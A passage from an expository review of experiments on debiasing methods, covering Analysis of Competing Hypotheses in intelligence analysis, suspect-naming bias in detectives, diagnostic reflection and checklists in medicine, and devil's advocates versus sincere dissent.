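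An analyst could make all these mistakes without favouring any hypothesis. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, similarly objects that Heuer blames failures of analysis on psychological bias and neglects errors of logic.

### Whether the method improves judgement

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on a real case, the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) describe the experiment in detail in a technical report. The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches and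 divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. Half of the participants had learned ACH from a short tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The task took at most two hours.

People tended to give more weight to new evidence if it supported an explanation they already favoured, but they rarely misread contrary evidence as support. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their rating of the next batch of evidence for it was 0.28 with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.36 without, which isn't a significant difference. Among those who had never been analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among former analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which also isn't a significant difference.

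So ACH may have reduced bias in novices, but that finding rests on seven people who used it and five who didn't. The statistical test also treated nine correlations from the same few people as independent. The people without ACH rated all the evidence at the end, while the others rated it as they read. Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

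Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization a problem with a right answer. They randomly assigned the analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session either before or after the task, which took up to half a day. Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, and that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. By Bayes's rule, the man most probably belonged to the Conda, who made up 30% of the population.

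| What the analysts did | Taught ACH first | Not yet taught ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on inconsistent evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
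| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

(Some totals are below 25 because not everyone's notes allowed a judgement.) The training changed how the analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but it didn't make them noticeably more accurate. This may be partly because the task required prior probabilities and ACH has no step for them. The Conda had a final probability of 46% and the Acanda, the smallest tribe, had 8%. Dividing these by the tribes' shares of the population gives about 1.5 and 1.6, so the 12 facts fitted the two tribes about equally well. Only the population figures could distinguish them, and the analysts trained in ACH used those figures less.

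The study had so few people that its result is compatible with ACH raising or lowering accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested ACH as analysts actually use it. The fifth step requires counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, but 19 of the 25 who had learned the method weighed the evidence on both sides. Given the arithmetic above, they may have been right.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) reports how accurately the same analysts estimated how probable each tribe was. Their estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. ACH did help analysts recognize which facts were useful. The ratings given by those who used it had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But within the ACH group,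 analysts who were better at rating the facts were hardly any more accurate in their probability estimates.

Two simple corrections, neither of which requires anyone to look for contrary evidence, helped much more than ACH did. The man could belong to only one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without. Scaling each analyst's figures to total 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and then averaging the scaled figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

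Critics could object that real intelligence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, participants used a background check and two informants of differing reliability to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Half used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The cases had no true answer, so the researchers measured whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another and with that person's own estimates of the sources' reliability.

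ACH gave no advantage on any of these measures. In both groups, the probabilities people gave the two possibilities added up to well over 100%, and people changed their minds too little. Based on their own estimates of the sources' reliability, their probabilities should have been 33 points from 50% on average, but were only 13 points away. When the same case appeared with the two possibilities swapped, the ACH group's answers differed by 22 points and the other group's by 18, and the gap between the groups was just short of statistical significance. In the ACH group, a claim from a source that was as likely to be wrong as right still had about 30% of the effect of a claim from a perfectly reliable one.

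In a 1999 study by Folker, ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not another. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) examined six experiments and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. It advises agencies not to make the method compulsory. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested whether ACH makes expert witnesses less likely to favour the side that hires them, using 159 mock experts. They, too, describe the existing support for ACH as limited.

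### Naming a suspect

Detectives face a problem much like the one that worried Heuer, because an early suspicion can shape how they interpret later evidence. In *Prime Suspect*, Barbara O'Brien (2009) gave people a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect partway through. Those who did were then more biased towards that suspect's guilt than people who hadn't yet named anyone, both in the evidence they wanted to pursue and in how they interpreted what they read.

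In a second experiment, O'Brien tested two remedies. The bias shrank when people named a suspect and then wrote down why they might be wrong, but not when they named a suspect and then listed others. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which rival hypotheses helped people solve Wason's task or made baseball fans less sure of the Expos, but those fans had to explain how another team could win. People can add a name to a list without thinking of any fact that points to that person or clears the first suspect.

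Both remedies take only a few minutes, but O'Brien measured how far people leaned towards their suspect, not how often they identified the culprit. If the first suspect is usually guilty, leaning less towards him could lead to more errors. In 2020, Enide Maegherman and colleagues also tested ACH in this setting. They gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what to ask next. Students trained in ACH mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, but so did students who had only read about cognitive bias. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix.

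### Reflection and checklists in medicine

Researchers can measure accuracy more easily in medicine, because they can use cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In the procedure that Silvia Mamede and her colleagues developed, a doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those she would expect but hasn't found. She does the same for other possible diagnoses before making a final choice. Like ACH, the procedure requires the doctor to consider contrary evidence and specific alternatives, but she also records the supporting evidence and doesn't have to count anything.

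Mamede and colleagues tested the reflection procedure in 2010 on 36 junior hospital doctors, half in their first year of specialist training and half in their second. The doctors first evaluated a set of cases, then quickly diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. The second-year doctors did worse on these misleading cases than on others, apparently because the earlier diagnoses came readily to mind. The doctors' diagnoses improved when they went through the misleading cases again using the procedure. They all used it on a second reading, so rereading the cases may account for some of the improvement.

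The benefit seems to depend on how hard the case is. In *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte found that reflection helped doctors with complex, unusual cases but made no difference on simple ones, where their first impressions were already good. Writing everything out also takes much longer than recognizing a familiar illness. Suppose 20 of a doctor's next 100 patients are hard to diagnose, and reflection would raise her correct diagnoses among those 20 from 10 to 12 but make no difference for the other 80. If she reflects on every patient, she will reflect 50 times for each error she avoids. If she could pick out the hard cases, she would need to reflect only ten times per error avoided. But a misleading case may not feel hard, and the doctors in the 2010 experiment went wrong on cases where a diagnosis came easily.

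A checklist is quicker, and may contain either general prompts, such as whether the doctor has considered alternatives, or a list of possible causes of a symptom. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda found in 2013 that a list of possible causes helped medical students with difficult cases, but a general checklist against bias didn't. The listed causes could include one the student had overlooked, whereas O'Brien's participants had to come up with suspects themselves. In 2022, Staal and colleagues combined the results of trials of various reasoning aids for doctors, including checklists and guided reflection, and found a small average improvement in accuracy. Most such trials use written cases, in which somebody has already decided which findings to report. A doctor with a real patient also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and may make a mistake in those decisions.

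### Assigned and sincere critics

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured plan whatever he or she thinks of it. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups and individuals made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a complete counterplan based on opposite assumptions. With either method, preparing and discussing the criticism takes time.

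The comparison with an unchallenged expert shows that criticism can help, but not that an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the two in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate, even when they knew that the devil's advocate really held the view he had been told to defend. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for their original position. Both experiments measured the ideas people came up with, and neither shows that people ended up with fewer false beliefs.

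Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closer to measuring errors. In 2002, they reported that groups whose members sincerely disagreed initially searched for information more evenly than groups whose members all agreed, and that a devil's advocate had a smaller effect. In a 2006 experiment, groups had to choose the best of several job candidates, and each member knew different facts. Groups whose members began with different preferences chose the best candidate more often than groups whose members agreed on the wrong one. Disagreement helped even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate. The groups that disagreed also shared more of the facts they held.

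Sincerity may matter partly because a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose a committee is 70% sure that a plan is sound, and that a certain colleague would object to 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. If she objects, the committee's confidence should fall to 44% before she gives any reason. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the content of his argument can count as evidence. His colleagues may also easily dismiss that argument as part of his role, and then feel that they have tested the plan. However, a manager cannot order sincere dissent, and can only choose people who are likely to disagree and avoid punishing them when they do.

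The source of an objection should matter less when the objection leads to a test. The critical partners who helped the card players in Maine were also assigned their role, but they could play cards as well as argue. If a card broke the player's rule, it did so whether or not the partner had believed the objection.
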